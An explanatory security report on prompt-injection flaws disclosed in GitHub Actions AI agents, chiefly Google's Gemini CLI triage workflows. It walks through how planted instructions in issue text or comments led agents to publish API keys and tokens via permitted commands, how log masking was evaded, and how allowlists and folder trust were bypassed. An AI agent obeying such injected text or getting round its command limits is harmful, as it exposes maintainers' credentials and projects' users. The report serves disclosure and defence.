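# Prompt-injection flaws disclosed in Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub AI agent Actions in 2025

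## How outside text reaches AI agents in GitHub workflows

GitHub is a website where programmers store code in repositories and work on it together. Anyone with an account can report a problem in a public repository by opening an issue, comment on an existing one, or propose a change by opening a pull request, but only people with write access can alter the repository itself. GitHub also runs an automation service, GitHub Actions, which performs tasks such as testing code and publishing releases when something happens in a repository. During 2025, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub released products for this service that run AI agents on issues, comments and pull requests. An agent here is a program that sends text to a language model and carries out the commands the model returns, such as adding a label to an issue or running the project's tests.

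Outsiders write much of the text that such an agent reads, and a language model can't reliably distinguish the maintainers' instructions from those a stranger puts in a bug report. Prompt injection is text that exploits this weakness. In a plain chatbot it may only produce a bad answer, but an agent in a GitHub workflow usually runs on a machine that holds credentials, and it has tools that can publish them. Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, a report from the company Aikido Security, says that at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected, though only some of the workflows Aikido examined had a confirmed route to exploitation.

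Vendors responded to such reports by changing either an Action's defaults or its documentation. Changing the code or preset values protects users even if they do nothing, while adding a warning or recommendation to the documentation protects only those who read and follow it.

### Workflows, runners and credentials

A workflow is a file in a repository that lists steps for GitHub to run and names the trigger, the event that starts them. The steps form one or more jobs. Each job runs on a runner, usually a temporary virtual machine that GitHub supplies, though organizations can use machines of their own. A step can be a few lines of shell script, or it can call a GitHub Action, a reusable step that somebody has published in a repository for other projects to use. (The names are confusing: GitHub Actions is the whole service, and a GitHub Action is one such step.)

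Nearly every workflow with an AI agent uses two credentials. One is the API key, which the model provider uses to identify the project and bill it for use. Maintainers store the key as a secret, a value that GitHub keeps outside the workflow file and passes to the steps that need it. A stolen key generally works from any machine until someone revokes it.

The other is the GITHUB_TOKEN. GitHub creates a new one for each job and limits it to the repository that contains the workflow. It expires when the job finishes, or after at most six hours on GitHub's own runners. The workflow sets the token's permissions. A job that sorts issues might need to read code and write to issues; a token with write permission for code can change files and releases. The token's short life offers limited protection because, as GitHub's *Compromised runners* explains, an attacker can automate the theft and use the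 token within fractions of a second. Apart from two events that exist to start workflows on request, nothing a job does with its GITHUB_TOKEN starts another workflow, so a comment that one agent posts with this token will not trigger a second agent.

Some workflows use OpenID Connect (OIDC) to avoid storing long-lived cloud keys in GitHub, where they could be stolen. As GitHub's *OpenID Connect* describes the exchange, the owner of a cloud account first tells the cloud provider which repositories and workflows to trust. When a job runs, one of its steps requests an OIDC token, a signed statement from GitHub of which repository, branch and workflow the job belongs to. The cloud provider checks the statement against the owner's conditions and returns an access token that lasts only as long as the job. The OIDC token shows which workflow is running, but not whether the step requesting it is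 still doing what the maintainers intended.

### One issue from start to finish

Suppose a public project uses an agent to sort new issues, and a stranger opens one. The `issues` event triggers the agent's workflow, so GitHub starts a runner and creates a GITHUB_TOKEN that can write to issues. The runner passes the project's API key to the step that runs the agent. Both credentials are on the runner before anyone on the project has looked at the issue.

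The agent step builds a prompt from the maintainers' fixed request (read this issue, choose a label) and the stranger's title and description. It sends the prompt to the model provider, using the API key to identify itself. The model runs on the provider's servers, and the prompt normally contains neither the API key nor the GITHUB_TOKEN. The model returns text that can include a tool call, a structured request to run a particular command or function. The agent program on the runner runs the command if it matches the tool allowlist, the list of commands the agent may use without approval. For instance, GitHub's command-line program can use the GITHUB_TOKEN to edit an issue. The agent sends the command's output back to the model, and the process repeats until the model returns a final answer.

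The result appears on GitHub as a label, a comment or an edited description, and the runner also leaves a log. On a public repository, any GitHub user can read all of these, so the stranger who supplied the input can also read the output without logging in to the runner. If the crash description also contained instructions and the model followed them, the attacker would in effect have chosen the tool call, and every other stage would look normal.

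### Which triggers give outsiders a way in

An outsider with a GitHub account can set off any of the four triggers below on a public repository. The triggers differ in whose version of the workflow file GitHub runs and which credentials are on the runner.

| Trigger | What sets it off | Workflow file | Credentials when an outsider sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| `issues` | Opening or editing an issue | The project's own | Secrets, and a GITHUB_TOKEN with the declared permissions |
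| `issue_comment` | A comment on an issue or a pull request | The project's own | Secrets, and a GITHUB_TOKEN with the declared permissions |
| `pull_request` | Opening or updating a pull request | The version in the pull request | No secrets, and a read-only GITHUB_TOKEN |
| `pull_request_target` | Opening or updating a pull request | The project's own | Secrets, and a GITHUB_TOKEN that can have write permission |

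The `pull_request` row reflects a special rule for forks. Outsiders cannot add a branch to a project, so they copy the repository to their own account (the copy is a fork), change the code there, and open a pull request from it. With this trigger, GitHub runs the workflow file from the proposed merge, so an outsider can rewrite the workflow itself. According to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, runs from forks therefore get a read-only token and no other secrets. A pull request from a branch inside the repository comes from someone who already has write access, and its runs do get the secrets.

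Under the fork rule, an AI agent that runs on `pull_request` and depends on a provider's API key cannot reach its model when the pull request comes from a fork, because the key is a secret. Maintainers who want AI reviews of outside contributions therefore have a reason to switch to `pull_request_target`, which looks almost the same in a workflow file. Fiedler and Larson (2026), in *De-fanging dangerous triggers in GitHub Actions across an organization*, explain that GitHub built this trigger for chores such as labeling, where the workflow never uses the contributor's code. A workflow that downloads and runs that code anyway can give it access to the project's secrets, a well-known mistake that security researchers call a "pwn request".

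GitHub has tightened `pull_request_target` in stages. In *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025), GitHub announced that from December 8, 2025 the workflow file would always come from the repository's default branch. Until then, an attacker could open a pull request against an old branch and trigger a vulnerable workflow that the maintainers had already fixed on the default branch. In June of the following year, GitHub (2026) released a new version of `actions/checkout`, the standard Action for downloading a repository's code, which stops with an error in the common cases where a workflow would fetch a fork's code under this trigger. GitHub then planned to block the trigger in public repositories unless a project's policy expressly allows it. In *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026), it postponed enforcement from November 2 to December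 2, 2026.

These changes only partly address the risk to AI agents. None of them restricts `issues` or `issue_comment`, which a stranger can trigger by opening an issue or posting a comment. The new checkout behavior guards against running a stranger's code, but prompt injection only requires the agent to read a stranger's text, such as a pull request title.

### Two routes into the prompt

In the simpler route, the workflow file pastes the outside text into the agent's prompt. GitHub gives the workflow the details of each event, and an expression such as `github.event.issue.body` stands for whatever the outsider typed. Vendors' own examples did this. OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*, the README for the company's Action as of October 2025, contains a sample code-review workflow whose prompt ends with the pull request's title and body under a row of dashes. A maintainer or an automatic scanner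 can spot this route by reading the workflow file.

The other route is through the agent's tools, so the outside text doesn't appear in the original prompt. That prompt may contain only the maintainers' words and an issue number, and the agent then fetches the issue, its comments or the files in a pull request. The model processes the outsider's text in the tool results along with everything else, so the absence of outside text from the original prompt is no evidence that the workflow is safe. In tests of Anthropic's Claude Code Action, Daelman found that once an outsider could start the workflow, leaking a privileged token was almost always possible, even when Claude had gathered the text itself.

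Fetched text can also change after the event that triggers the run. A tool returns whatever is on the page when the agent reads it, whereas a pasted issue body is the body as it stood when the event occurred. Fetched text can also come from more people. Several Actions run an actor check, which stops the run if the person who triggered it lacks write access. This prevents a stranger from starting the agent directly, but it offers much less protection when a maintainer asks the agent to look into a stranger's issue. The maintainer passes the check, and the agent then reads text by someone who would have failed it.

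### Why the cure for shell injection does not cure prompt injection

GitHub workflows were vulnerable to injection before anyone added language models to them. GitHub has described workflow injection as one of the most common vulnerabilities in the projects it hosts. GitHub's *Script injections* explains that the older kind, shell injection, is possible because GitHub replaces each expression in a script with its value before the shell (the program that interprets typed commands) reads the script. If the value contains the right punctuation, the shell treats part of it as a new command.

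The standard fix is to put the value in an environment variable first. In the template below, `agent` stands for any AI agent that a workflow can start from the command line.

```yaml
# Open to shell injection and to prompt injection
- run: |
    agent --prompt "Choose a label for this issue: ${{ github.event.issue.body }}"

# Closed to shell injection, still open to prompt injection
- env:
    ISSUE_BODY: ${{ github.event.issue.body }}
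  run: |
    agent --prompt "Choose a label for this issue: $ISSUE_BODY"
```

In the upper step, a quotation mark in the issue body can end the prompt early, and the shell will try to run what follows, regardless of what the model does. Fiedler and Larson describe a similar attack in April 2026 on the Python package elementary-data, whose workflow put the text of comments straight into a shell script. With one comment, the attacker committed a malicious file and got the project's own release process to publish it.

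In the lower step, the shell works out where the command begins and ends before it fills in `$ISSUE_BODY`, so it treats quotation marks and semicolons in the body as plain characters. For an ordinary issue, however, both steps send the model the same string, a request from the maintainers followed by the stranger's text. The environment variable protects the boundary between data and shell commands, which the shell enforces by fixed rules of grammar. No such rules separate a request in English from a bug report in English. A row of dashes or a pair of quotation marks may make the model more likely to treat the report as material to analyze, but they can't guarantee it, and the outsider can type them too.

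Passing issue text through environment variables, as GitHub advises for scripts, is worthwhile because it removes an attack that works every time. It leaves one that depends on how the model responds, so a step that follows the advice isn't necessarily safe. Daelman found this setup in Google's own repository for Gemini CLI, where the agent still leaked credentials in a test.

### Why an agent can often read the keys

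Every running program has an environment, a set of named values it can look up, and any program it starts normally gets a copy. Developers often pass API keys this way to keep them out of the code. But agents often start other programs. If an agent's environment contains the API key and it opens a shell to carry out a tool call, the shell gets the key too, unless the agent's developers remove it. One standard command then lists every value in the environment. The model can also leak the key without seeing it, because a command can refer to a variable by name and the shell fills in the value. A tool call that posts a comment may therefore publish a key that never appeared in the prompt.

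Keeping the key out of the environment makes it harder to steal but doesn't fully protect it. When a workflow puts a secret directly into a script, the runner stores that script on disk, where other programs may be able to read it. GitHub clears from memory any secrets the workflow never mentions, but warns that a determined attacker can recover the GITHUB_TOKEN and any secret the workflow does mention. The risk depends heavily on which account the agent runs under, because the default account on a runner typically has administrator rights, and an administrator can inspect the memory of other programs. OpenAI routed its API key through a proxy, a separate program that passes requests on to the model provider, but still cautioned that Codex could read the key if it could reach the proxy's memory.

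GitHub also masks secrets in workflow logs to catch accidental leaks, but says this is not a true security boundary because an attacker can split or disguise the value before printing it. An agent with a tool for editing issues can bypass the log and put the secret in an issue's title or description. Even a tool allowlist that excludes general shell access and permits only issue editing, a natural choice for a project that wants its issues sorted, therefore lets the agent write to a public page.

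### The products released in 2025

Anthropic made its coding agent, Claude Code, generally available on May 22, 2025, the day it launched the Claude Opus 4 model, and announced support for background tasks through GitHub Actions. Claude Code Action provides this support. Developers can mention Claude in an issue or pull request to have it answer a question or change code, or they can write a workflow that starts it automatically. In August, Anthropic released a narrower Action, Claude Code Security Review, which is covered in the later Comment and Control report. Anthropic's *Automate security reviews with Claude Code* describes it as checking each new pull request for vulnerabilities and posting comments beside the code concerned.

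Google released run-gemini-cli in beta in August 2025. The company had been using its Gemini CLI agent to handle a large number of requests on the agent's own repository, and outside contributors asked for the workflows. Google's announcement, *Meet your new AI coding teammate*, offered three workflows: one to label and prioritize new issues, one to review pull requests, and one to respond when somebody mentions the agent in a comment. It also promoted command allowlists and a form of OIDC login as safeguards. Both were available from the start, though a given workflow did not necessarily use them well.

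OpenAI released codex-action as part of the general release of its Codex agent, according to DQIndia's *OpenAI’s Codex coding agent hits general availability with new tools*. OpenAI's *Codex is now generally available* (2025) dates that release to October 6. The Action installs Codex on the runner and gives it a prompt that the maintainers choose. OpenAI's example was a bot that reviews pull requests.

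GitHub had two products, AI Inference and the Copilot coding agent. AI Inference, also from 2025, is an Action that sends a prompt to a model and makes the reply available to later steps. Daelman hesitated to class it with agents such as Claude Code because it can act on a repository only if the maintainers turn on an option that connects the model to GitHub's tools. The Copilot coding agent, which GitHub introduced in May 2025, is a hosted agent that maintainers do not add to their own workflow files. They assign it an issue, and it works on a runner inside GitHub Actions and opens a pull request with the result.

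The 2025 flaws are those in the versions of these products that vendors released that year. They include some that researchers reported privately in 2025 but published only in 2026, because anyone who used the 2025 releases in the vulnerable configuration was exposed. Findings from later versions are relevant to the 2025 cases only where they show whether a fix or safeguard worked.

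## Google: the Gemini CLI issue triage leak

Gemini CLI is Google's open-source coding agent, and its maintainers used it to triage issues on its GitHub repository. In December 2025, Daelman reported that a stranger could make this triage workflow publish the project's credentials by opening an issue. Google fixed the workflow within four days of hearing from Aikido. In 2026, other researchers found new ways to reach the workflow's credentials and extracted live ones from a similar workflow in another Google repository.

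### What the triage workflow was for

Gemini CLI's *Automation and triage processes*, a guide for contributors, describes the workflow as the first bot people encounter when they open an issue. It runs as soon as someone opens or reopens an issue. A Gemini model compares the title and body with the maintainers' guidelines and picks a label for the product area, a label for the kind of issue, and a priority from P0 (critical) to P3 (low). It can also flag reports that lack logs or concern a version more than six releases old. A second workflow runs every hour and catches issues the first one missed.

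An actor check would have defeated the bot's purpose, which was to label bug reports immediately, because most people who report bugs have no write access. Any GitHub user could therefore start the agent and write the text it would analyze.

The issue's text went directly into the prompt. The workflow copied the title and body into two environment variables, and the second step of the maintainers' numbered instructions told the model to review both values. Using environment variables stopped shell injection but not prompt injection. The workflow file was public, so an attacker could read the instructions and write an issue to fit them.

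### The credentials and the four commands

Daelman lists three credentials the agent could access: the Gemini API key, a Google Cloud access token, and the job's GITHUB_TOKEN, which had read and write access to code, issues and pull requests.

The tool allowlist had four entries, all of them shell commands. Three of them call `gh`, GitHub's command-line program.

| Allowed command | Ordinary use | Use to an attacker |
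|---|---|---|
| `echo` | Prints text | Can put text in the run's public log, where GitHub masks secrets it recognizes |
| `gh issue view` | Fetches an issue | Can bring more outside text to the model |
| `gh issue comment` | Posts a comment | Can publish any text under an issue |
| `gh issue edit` | Changes labels, title or description | Can replace the description with any text |

Nothing on the list is meant for downloading a file, running a script or contacting an outside server. But the command for adding labels, `gh issue edit`, can also rewrite an issue's title and description, and GitHub's write permission for issues covers both actions.

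### How a permitted edit published a secret

The test issue opened with an ordinary complaint about a login button. Below it, Daelman had added a passage formatted like an extract from GEMINI.md, the file where a project keeps its standing instructions for Gemini CLI. In this passage, Daelman instructed the model to finish step 3 of its task and then replace the issue's description with the values of two environment variables, the Gemini key and the GITHUB_TOKEN. The model treated this as a genuine instruction and issued the command to do so.

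The command needed to contain only the variables' names. The shell could fill in the values before starting `gh`, which then sent the text to GitHub as the new description, where GitHub's log masking did not apply. Daelman adds that the same method could have exposed the Google Cloud token, which the test issue did not request.

The attacker only had to choose the text that an approved command would publish, and did not need arbitrary code execution, which is the ability to run any program on someone else's machine. An allowlist that checks command names would not have stopped the leak, and Gemini CLI may not have been enforcing one. According to Google's April 2026 advisory, reproduced in Miggo's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g*, earlier versions ignored such lists when running in a mode that approves every tool call.

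Aikido ran the test on a private fork of the repository with debug or test credentials, and the test involved no valid Google token. It showed that Google's workflow would carry out the injected command, not that anyone had stolen a live key. Daelman doesn't report how many attempts it took. The number would be useful because a model can obey an injected instruction on one run and ignore it on the next, although an attacker who failed could open another issue.

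### The rest of the PromptPwnd report

Aikido uses the name PromptPwnd for a general pattern and the Gemini leak as its worked example. In this pattern, a workflow puts outside text into a prompt, and the agent that reads the prompt has both a valuable credential and a tool that can use or publish that credential. Daelman extends the pattern to GitLab, a GitHub competitor with its own automation service, and briefly covers risky settings in products from Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub.

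The evidence for the wider claims is weaker. Aikido did not name the Fortune 500 companies it counted as affected, of which it said there were at least five, and it withheld details of other vulnerable workflows until their owners had fixed them. This is normal while a flaw remains open, but readers can't tell whether "affected" means that Aikido obtained a secret in a test or that a workflow file matched the pattern. Daelman notes that even some of the confirmed attack routes required the attacker to already be a collaborator on the project. CyberScoop's *More evidence your AI agents can be turned against you*, a news article from the same week, attributes the findings to Aikido and adds no test of its own.

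In the summary, Daelman says Aikido was the first to identify and disclose the pattern, and calls the Gemini case the first confirmed demonstration in the real world. Further down, he calls the case "one of the first verified instances". That claim is easier to defend because, as CyberScoop noted, earlier research had already shown that agents could mistake outside content for instructions. Aikido's contribution was to show that a workflow from a major vendor's own repository would leak credentials, though "real world" somewhat overstates a test run in a private fork with test keys.

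Aikido sells software that scans code and workflow files for flaws like these, so it had a commercial interest in presenting the problem as widespread. Daelman first recommends that readers check their repositories with the company's scanner, which has a free version, and ends with a list of its features. The second option is a set of detection rules that Aikido published for Opengrep, an open-source program that searches code for risky patterns. Other security vendors can use the rules too. Such rules can find an issue body pasted into a prompt, or a setting that lets anyone start an agent, but they cannot predict whether a particular model will follow a particular injected instruction. A match is therefore a reason to investigate a workflow but doesn't prove that it leaks.

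Daelman also makes four recommendations. The first, to withhold tools that write to issues or pull requests, would have stopped the test attack on Gemini CLI. The second, to keep outside text out of prompts or else sanitize it, is hard to follow here because a triage agent has to read the issue and nobody has a dependable way to sanitize English. The third, to treat the model's output as untrusted code, would have helped if the workflow had checked each command's arguments as well as its name. The fourth, to restrict the IP addresses from which a GitHub token works, limits the damage after a theft but would not have protected the Gemini key.

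### What Google changed in the workflow

Daelman reports that Google fixed the repository within four days, but doesn't describe the patch. According to the release notes in changelogs-info's *Gemini CLI Changelog*, the maintainers restricted the triage workflow to `echo` in February 2026, so the agent could evidently still run at least one other command until then.

By April 2026 the workflow also gave the agent's step an empty GITHUB_TOKEN. In a note beside the setting, quoted in Pillar Security's report *My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026), the maintainers explain that the step runs on untrusted input and should get no token. This setting may have been the four-day repair or a later addition.

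An empty token blocks the December attack in two ways. The agent's environment no longer holds a GitHub credential to leak, and `gh` cannot log in, so an injected edit would fail even if the allowlist permitted it. The agent is also limited to `echo`. The model only prints its choice of labels, and another part of the workflow applies them.

That arrangement is closer to what Google had promised at launch in August 2025. Its announcement told users that they could enforce "the principle of least privilege" by approving every shell command the agent could run. The triage workflow had a list of approved commands, and the test attack needed only commands on it. Least privilege usually means giving a program only the access its task requires, which for triage is the ability to set a few labels. Approving a shell command allows everything the command can do, which here included overwriting the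 issue with a password. Google had also suggested giving the agent its own identity with precisely chosen permissions. This would limit what an attacker could do with a stolen token, but an identity that can label issues can also edit them.

### Whether the published examples changed

Google's own workflow was one of many. Google's *Issue Triage Workflows*, the README for the published examples, describes two ways to set them up, either by running a command in Gemini CLI or by downloading the files into the repository. Both create a separate copy, so if Google later improves the example, existing copies stay the same until somebody replaces them. According to release notes in devops-actions' *Run Gemini CLI* (2025), 573 repositories were using the Action in November 2025.

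Projects outside Google had built similar workflows. Glama's *Gemini Issue Triage*, for example, is based on an earlier version of Google's Action. It starts when anyone opens an issue and gives the agent's step both a GitHub token and the Gemini key. A repair in the gemini-cli repository could not fix workflows like this one.

Google revised its examples in November 2025, before Aikido published, to match the workflows in the Action's own repository. Google made a thorough security revision in late April 2026, after Lisichkin's team at Pillar told it that the examples were spreading the vulnerable pattern. The code changes in Google's *Modernize example workflows for trust and security* show the old and new versions.

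Before then, the example for scheduled triage already had an empty GITHUB_TOKEN, with the same explanatory note as Google's own workflow. But its allowlist included `printenv`, which prints environment variables, along with `echo` and `jq`, which processes structured data. The example assistants, which respond to requests in issues and pull requests, had a working GitHub token and could use `cat`, `head` and `tail` to read files.

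Google replaced all of these with `read_file`, a tool built into Gemini CLI. The triage agent now returns its labels as the final answer instead of writing them to a file with a shell command. In the assistant workflows, the step that downloads the repository no longer leaves a GitHub credential on disk. Outside text still reaches the model, but now an earlier step writes the title and body to a file in JSON, a standard format for structured data, and the prompt loads that file. JSON can mark outside text, as a row of dashes can, but it can't stop the model from following instructions in that text.

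Google's *Gemini-CLI Specific GitHub Actions (GHA) Trust Guidance*, which accompanied the new examples, advises users whose workflows read untrusted text to give the agent few tools and a token with minimal permissions, such as read-only access to issues. It also says a maintainer should preferably start each pull request review by hand. The guidance and the revised examples are both documentation changes.

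### Whether the repair held

In April 2026, Pillar's researchers tested a similar live triage workflow in google/draco, another public Google repository. They opened an issue, and the agent again used `gh issue edit` to publish secrets. It copied its environment variables into the issue's public description, including the real Gemini key and credentials for an OIDC login. Pillar blanked the description, and Google deleted the issues the same day. Lisichkin found the same vulnerable workflow in at least eight Google repositories besides gemini-cli, so Google had not applied whatever fix it made in December to the others.

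The workflow in gemini-cli itself was harder to exploit because the maintainers had left the GITHUB_TOKEN empty in the agent's environment. But an earlier step had downloaded the repository with the standard checkout Action, which by default saves a copy of the token in a configuration file on the runner's disk. Since Gemini CLI was not enforcing the allowlist, an injected command could read that file and send its contents to the attacker's server. The command could also keep the job running for another five minutes so that the token stayed valid.

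The token could not change code, but it could start other workflows. One was a smoke test (a quick check that the software runs), which had write access to the code and would run whichever version of the project the caller specified. An attacker could point the smoke test at a fork, steal its stronger token and push changes to the main branch of Gemini CLI, from which they would reach the program's users. Lisichkin reproduced the whole chain in Pillar's own GitHub organization, after relaxing the prompt so that the model would follow the injected text. His test is good evidence of what an attacker could do after a successful injection, but little evidence of how often one would succeed against Google's actual prompt.

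Google disabled the workflow in several repositories while it worked on a fix. When Pillar's researchers examined the gemini-cli version again in June, the checkout step no longer saved the token, and the allowlist permitted only `echo` and `read_file`. The workflow still logged in to Google Cloud, however, and Google's login Action had written a credentials file to the runner's disk. *A WIF Of Fresh Access* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes a first attempt to extract that file using only the two permitted tools. The agent had to read the file and print it to the public log in groups of four characters, so that GitHub's masking would not recognize it. In a test copy, the agent printed about 900 characters of a token more than 3,000 characters long before it lost track. A short allowlist can therefore make theft much harder when the agent keeps to it.

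Gemini CLI did not apply the list in this case either, because the workflow used a setting name that newer versions no longer read. With every shell command available, an injected instruction could send the entire file to an outside server. An attacker with the file could act as the workflow's service account, a Google Cloud identity for software, and through it as any other service account in the same cloud project. One of those accounts had Editor rights, which allow changes to most of a project's resources.

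Google said the project was a sandbox used only for Gemini CLI triage. The risk was greater for its customers, because the excessive permission came from a setup script that Google supplied with the Action. By June 17, six days after Pillar's report, Google had narrowed the permission in the script and configured Gemini CLI to ignore the credentials file. Lisichkin reports that Google confirmed the fix in August. The new script protects projects that set up their login after the change, but projects that had already run the old script would have to correct the permission themselves.

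### An API key in an issue comment

Other researchers made Google's Action leak its key without editing an issue. The security engineer Aonan Guan published the finding on April 15, 2026, under the name "Comment and Control". ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces the post. Guan first found the weakness in an Anthropic product, then tested it on other agents with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University.

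The Gemini workflow they tested put an issue's title, body and comments into the prompt, with some of this text in a section of additional content at the end. The attacker opened an issue with an injected instruction in its title, then added comments that reinforced it. Techzine describes the text that made the attack work as a fake instruction section. Like Daelman's imitation of GEMINI.md, it copied the layout of trusted text. Gemini then posted the complete API key as a public comment on the issue.

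Comments let an attacker build up the deception over several messages instead of fitting it into a single bug report. The agent could also leak the secret through comments. If a project had responded to the PromptPwnd report by removing only `gh issue edit`, an agent that could still post comments could have published the key.

Google accepted the report through its vulnerability reward program and paid $1,337. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that, according to Guan, Google fixed the flaw by adding "guardrail prompts" to the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives first. The agent's tools did not change. Guan believed the underlying risk remained because an attacker who got past the new prompts could still use the same commands.

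Google's example prompts already contained such rules before the April revision. One told the assistant to treat all user input as untrusted, and another told the triage model to use issue text only as material for analysis. Such rules can make an attack fail more often. They may also reach more projects than a revised workflow file would. Google says the triage prompts come with the Action and apply unless a project substitutes its own, so if Google put the guardrails there, projects that kept the standard prompts would get them automatically.

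The protection still depends on the model recognizing an attack. Lisichkin reports that the model refused five researchers who asked for secrets by name, but then ran Pillar's command, which didn't mention secrets.

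## Google: tool limits and folder trust in unattended runs

Since a model recognizes only some attacks, a workflow needs limits that hold even when an attack gets past the model. Gemini CLI had two such limits, but until April 2026 neither worked properly in the unattended runs that GitHub workflows rely on. Google disclosed both weaknesses on April 24, 2026, in security advisory GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g. Gemini CLI automatically trusted configuration files in the folder where it ran, even if they came from a stranger's pull request. It also ignored a workflow's limits on shell commands when the workflow told it to approve every tool call.

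The advisory gives the two flaws a joint score of 10.0, the maximum on the CVSS scale for rating software flaws. Different researchers reported them to Google. An attacker exploiting the flaw in the command limits had to get the model to follow an injected instruction, but the folder-trust attack did not involve the model.

### Configuration files from a pull request

Elad Meged of Novee Security reported the folder-trust weakness. A project can keep its Gemini CLI settings in a folder called `.gemini`, so a workflow that downloads a pull request for review also downloads the contributor's version of those settings. Google's *Trusted Folders* explains that Gemini CLI can ask the user whether to trust a folder. If the user declines, it ignores the folder's settings and environment files and asks before running any tool. Nobody can answer the trust question on a runner, so Gemini CLI treated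 the folder as trusted in unattended runs, which Google calls headless mode.

Google Cloud's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), the official record for CVE-2026-12537, places the flaw in Gemini CLI's container launcher. The launcher starts the sandbox, a container meant to keep the agent away from the rest of the machine. It used text from `.env`, a file that sets environment variables, in a shell command without sanitizing it. This let an attacker use ordinary shell injection to run a command on the runner itself before the sandbox existed.

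Attackers could exploit other configuration files in similar ways. BoostSecurity's *Gemini CLI*, an entry in a catalog of developer tools that attackers can misuse, describes settings that name programs for Gemini CLI to run as it starts, for example to find extra tools. An attacker can choose those programs by changing the settings in a pull request. Careful prompts and tool allowlists don't prevent this because the commands run before the model has read anything. Kovacs notes in *Critical Gemini CLI Flaw Enabled Host Code Execution, Supply Chain Attacks* that Novee's attack needed neither a prompt injection nor a decision by the model.

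Novee's researchers said an outsider could reach any secrets, credentials and source code that the workflow could. An attacker would have gained little under the `pull_request` trigger, where a fork's run gets no secrets. A workflow that downloaded a fork's files under `pull_request_target`, or in response to a comment, could have exposed much more.

The maximum score therefore applies to a bad configuration, and not all scorers agreed on it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists 10.0 under version 4 of the CVSS scale but 7.8 under version 3. Google's advisory lists 10.0 under version 3. When the CVE record appeared in June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA marked exploitation as "none".

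### When a list of one command allowed them all

Gemini CLI normally asks for approval before it runs a command. Workflows often turn this off with `--yolo`, which approves every tool call, because a run that waits for an answer would never finish. The tool allowlist is then the main restriction on what the agent can do in the shell.

Google had added limits on individual shell commands in 2025 with the code change *feat: allow command-specific restrictions for ShellTool*. According to the documentation in that change, a list with an entry for one command would allow only that command. A later change, *feat(shell): Enable prefix matching for flexible command validation*, let an entry for `git` cover every command beginning with that word. Gemini CLI was also supposed to split chained commands and check each part.

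With `--yolo` on, those limits had no effect. According to the advisory, the danger arises when the list permits the shell tool in some form. In its example, a list that allowed only the harmless `echo` command let the agent run any shell command.

This undermined the main safety advice for these workflows. Google's 2025 announcement had recommended approving commands individually, and a maintainer who did so could reasonably but wrongly conclude from the short list in the workflow file that the agent could do little. An automatic scanner reading the file would have made the same mistake. If a project had removed `gh issue edit` from its list after the December 2025 triage leak but kept `echo`, the agent could still have edited issues under `--yolo`.

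Google's own maintainers had the same problem after they cut the gemini-cli triage workflow's list to `echo` in February 2026.

### Pillar's findings in Google's repositories

Pillar Security found the allowlist weakness by studying workflows that Google was running. Lisichkin writes that one of Pillar's automated scanners flagged the triage workflow in google/draco, which ran the agent with `--yolo`.

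The live test exposed a real Gemini key by putting one command inside another. The shell ran the inner command first and passed its output to the outer one. The inner command read the environment of the shell's parent process, which Linux makes available as a file, and the outer command, `gh issue edit`, published it. Removing the keys from the shell's own environment would not have protected them, because the shell could still read its parent's copy.

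In gemini-cli, an attacker who filed a malicious issue could have gained more access than the agent needed to label issues. The job's token could read code and packages, edit issues, start other workflows and set commit statuses, which show whether a change has passed its checks. The job could also request an OIDC token. Starting another workflow led to write access, though Pillar tested that escalation only in its own copy.

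The disclosure took just over a week:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 16 | Pillar reports the draco leak, and Google opens internal bug reports |
| April 17 | Pillar identifies more affected repositories and traces the pattern to Google's published examples; Google disables the workflow in several repositories |
| April 20 | Pillar submits the full chain against gemini-cli |
| April 24 | Google publishes the advisory, with fixed versions |

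Lisichkin writes in his summary that Google released a patch two days after the report. In his timeline, however, the advisory came eight days after the first report and four days after the full chain, although Google had contained part of the problem within a day.

Lisichkin also attributes the critical rating to the allowlist bypass he found. The CVE record does not support this, because it describes only the folder-trust weakness and credits Meged and another researcher, Devansh Batham. The advisory covers both flaws and credits Meged and Lisichkin. A security team that tracks flaws by CVE number could therefore miss the allowlist bypass. Upgrading fixes both flaws, but a team that stayed on an old version and only kept out strangers' configuration files would still be exposed to the bypass.

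### How far back the weaknesses go

Google's advisory and the CVE record list all versions of Gemini CLI before 0.39.1 and all versions of run-gemini-cli before 0.1.22 as affected. That covers every 2025 release, including the August beta. The advisory's database entry gives the version that introduced the flaws as unknown, so this cautious range is not evidence that anyone tested each old release.

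Google's *Gemini CLI release notes* (2026) show repeated work on permissions, which makes the range plausible. In September 2025, Google extended one form of allowlist to unattended runs. In November it added an experimental, opt-in policy engine that decides centrally which tool calls to allow. In January 2026 it added more detailed control of shell commands. According to the advisory, Gemini CLI did not enforce the command limits under `--yolo` until April.

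According to the January 2026 release notes, folders became untrusted by default. This suggests that a 2025 release with its standard settings loaded configuration from any folder, whether or not the run was attended. The exception for unattended runs became important once the default was stricter.

Two code changes from the following month show how that exception worked. On February 4, *fix(cli): allow restricted .env loading in untrusted sandboxed folders* (galz10, 2026) let Gemini CLI read four login-related variables from an untrusted folder and blocked all others. Google's automated code reviewer warned that the values could allow command injection, and galz10, a Gemini CLI maintainer, added a step to strip dangerous characters.

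Eight days later, *fix(core): improve headless mode detection for flags and query args* (galz10, 2026) made more unattended runs count as trusted, because some were still stopping with trust errors. These runs skipped the new filter, which applied only to untrusted folders. Google's developers had recognized that a stranger's `.env` file could be dangerous, but their defense did not cover workflows, where strangers' files are common.

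### What version 0.39.1 changed

From Gemini CLI 0.39.1, an unattended run loads a folder's configuration only if the workflow explicitly trusts the folder. Gemini CLI's policy engine now also enforces the tool allowlist under `--yolo`. According to Google's *Policy engine*, the engine compares each tool call with a set of rules and applies the matching rule with the highest priority to allow the call, deny it or ask the user.

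Lisichkin reports that Google also blocked commands hidden inside other commands, as in the draco test. Without that, an enforced list might still have failed, because a command that begins with permitted words can contain a forbidden one. Before the April revision, Google's example for scheduled triage told the model not to write such commands. An injected instruction could make the model ignore that rule, but the program now applies it to whatever the model writes.

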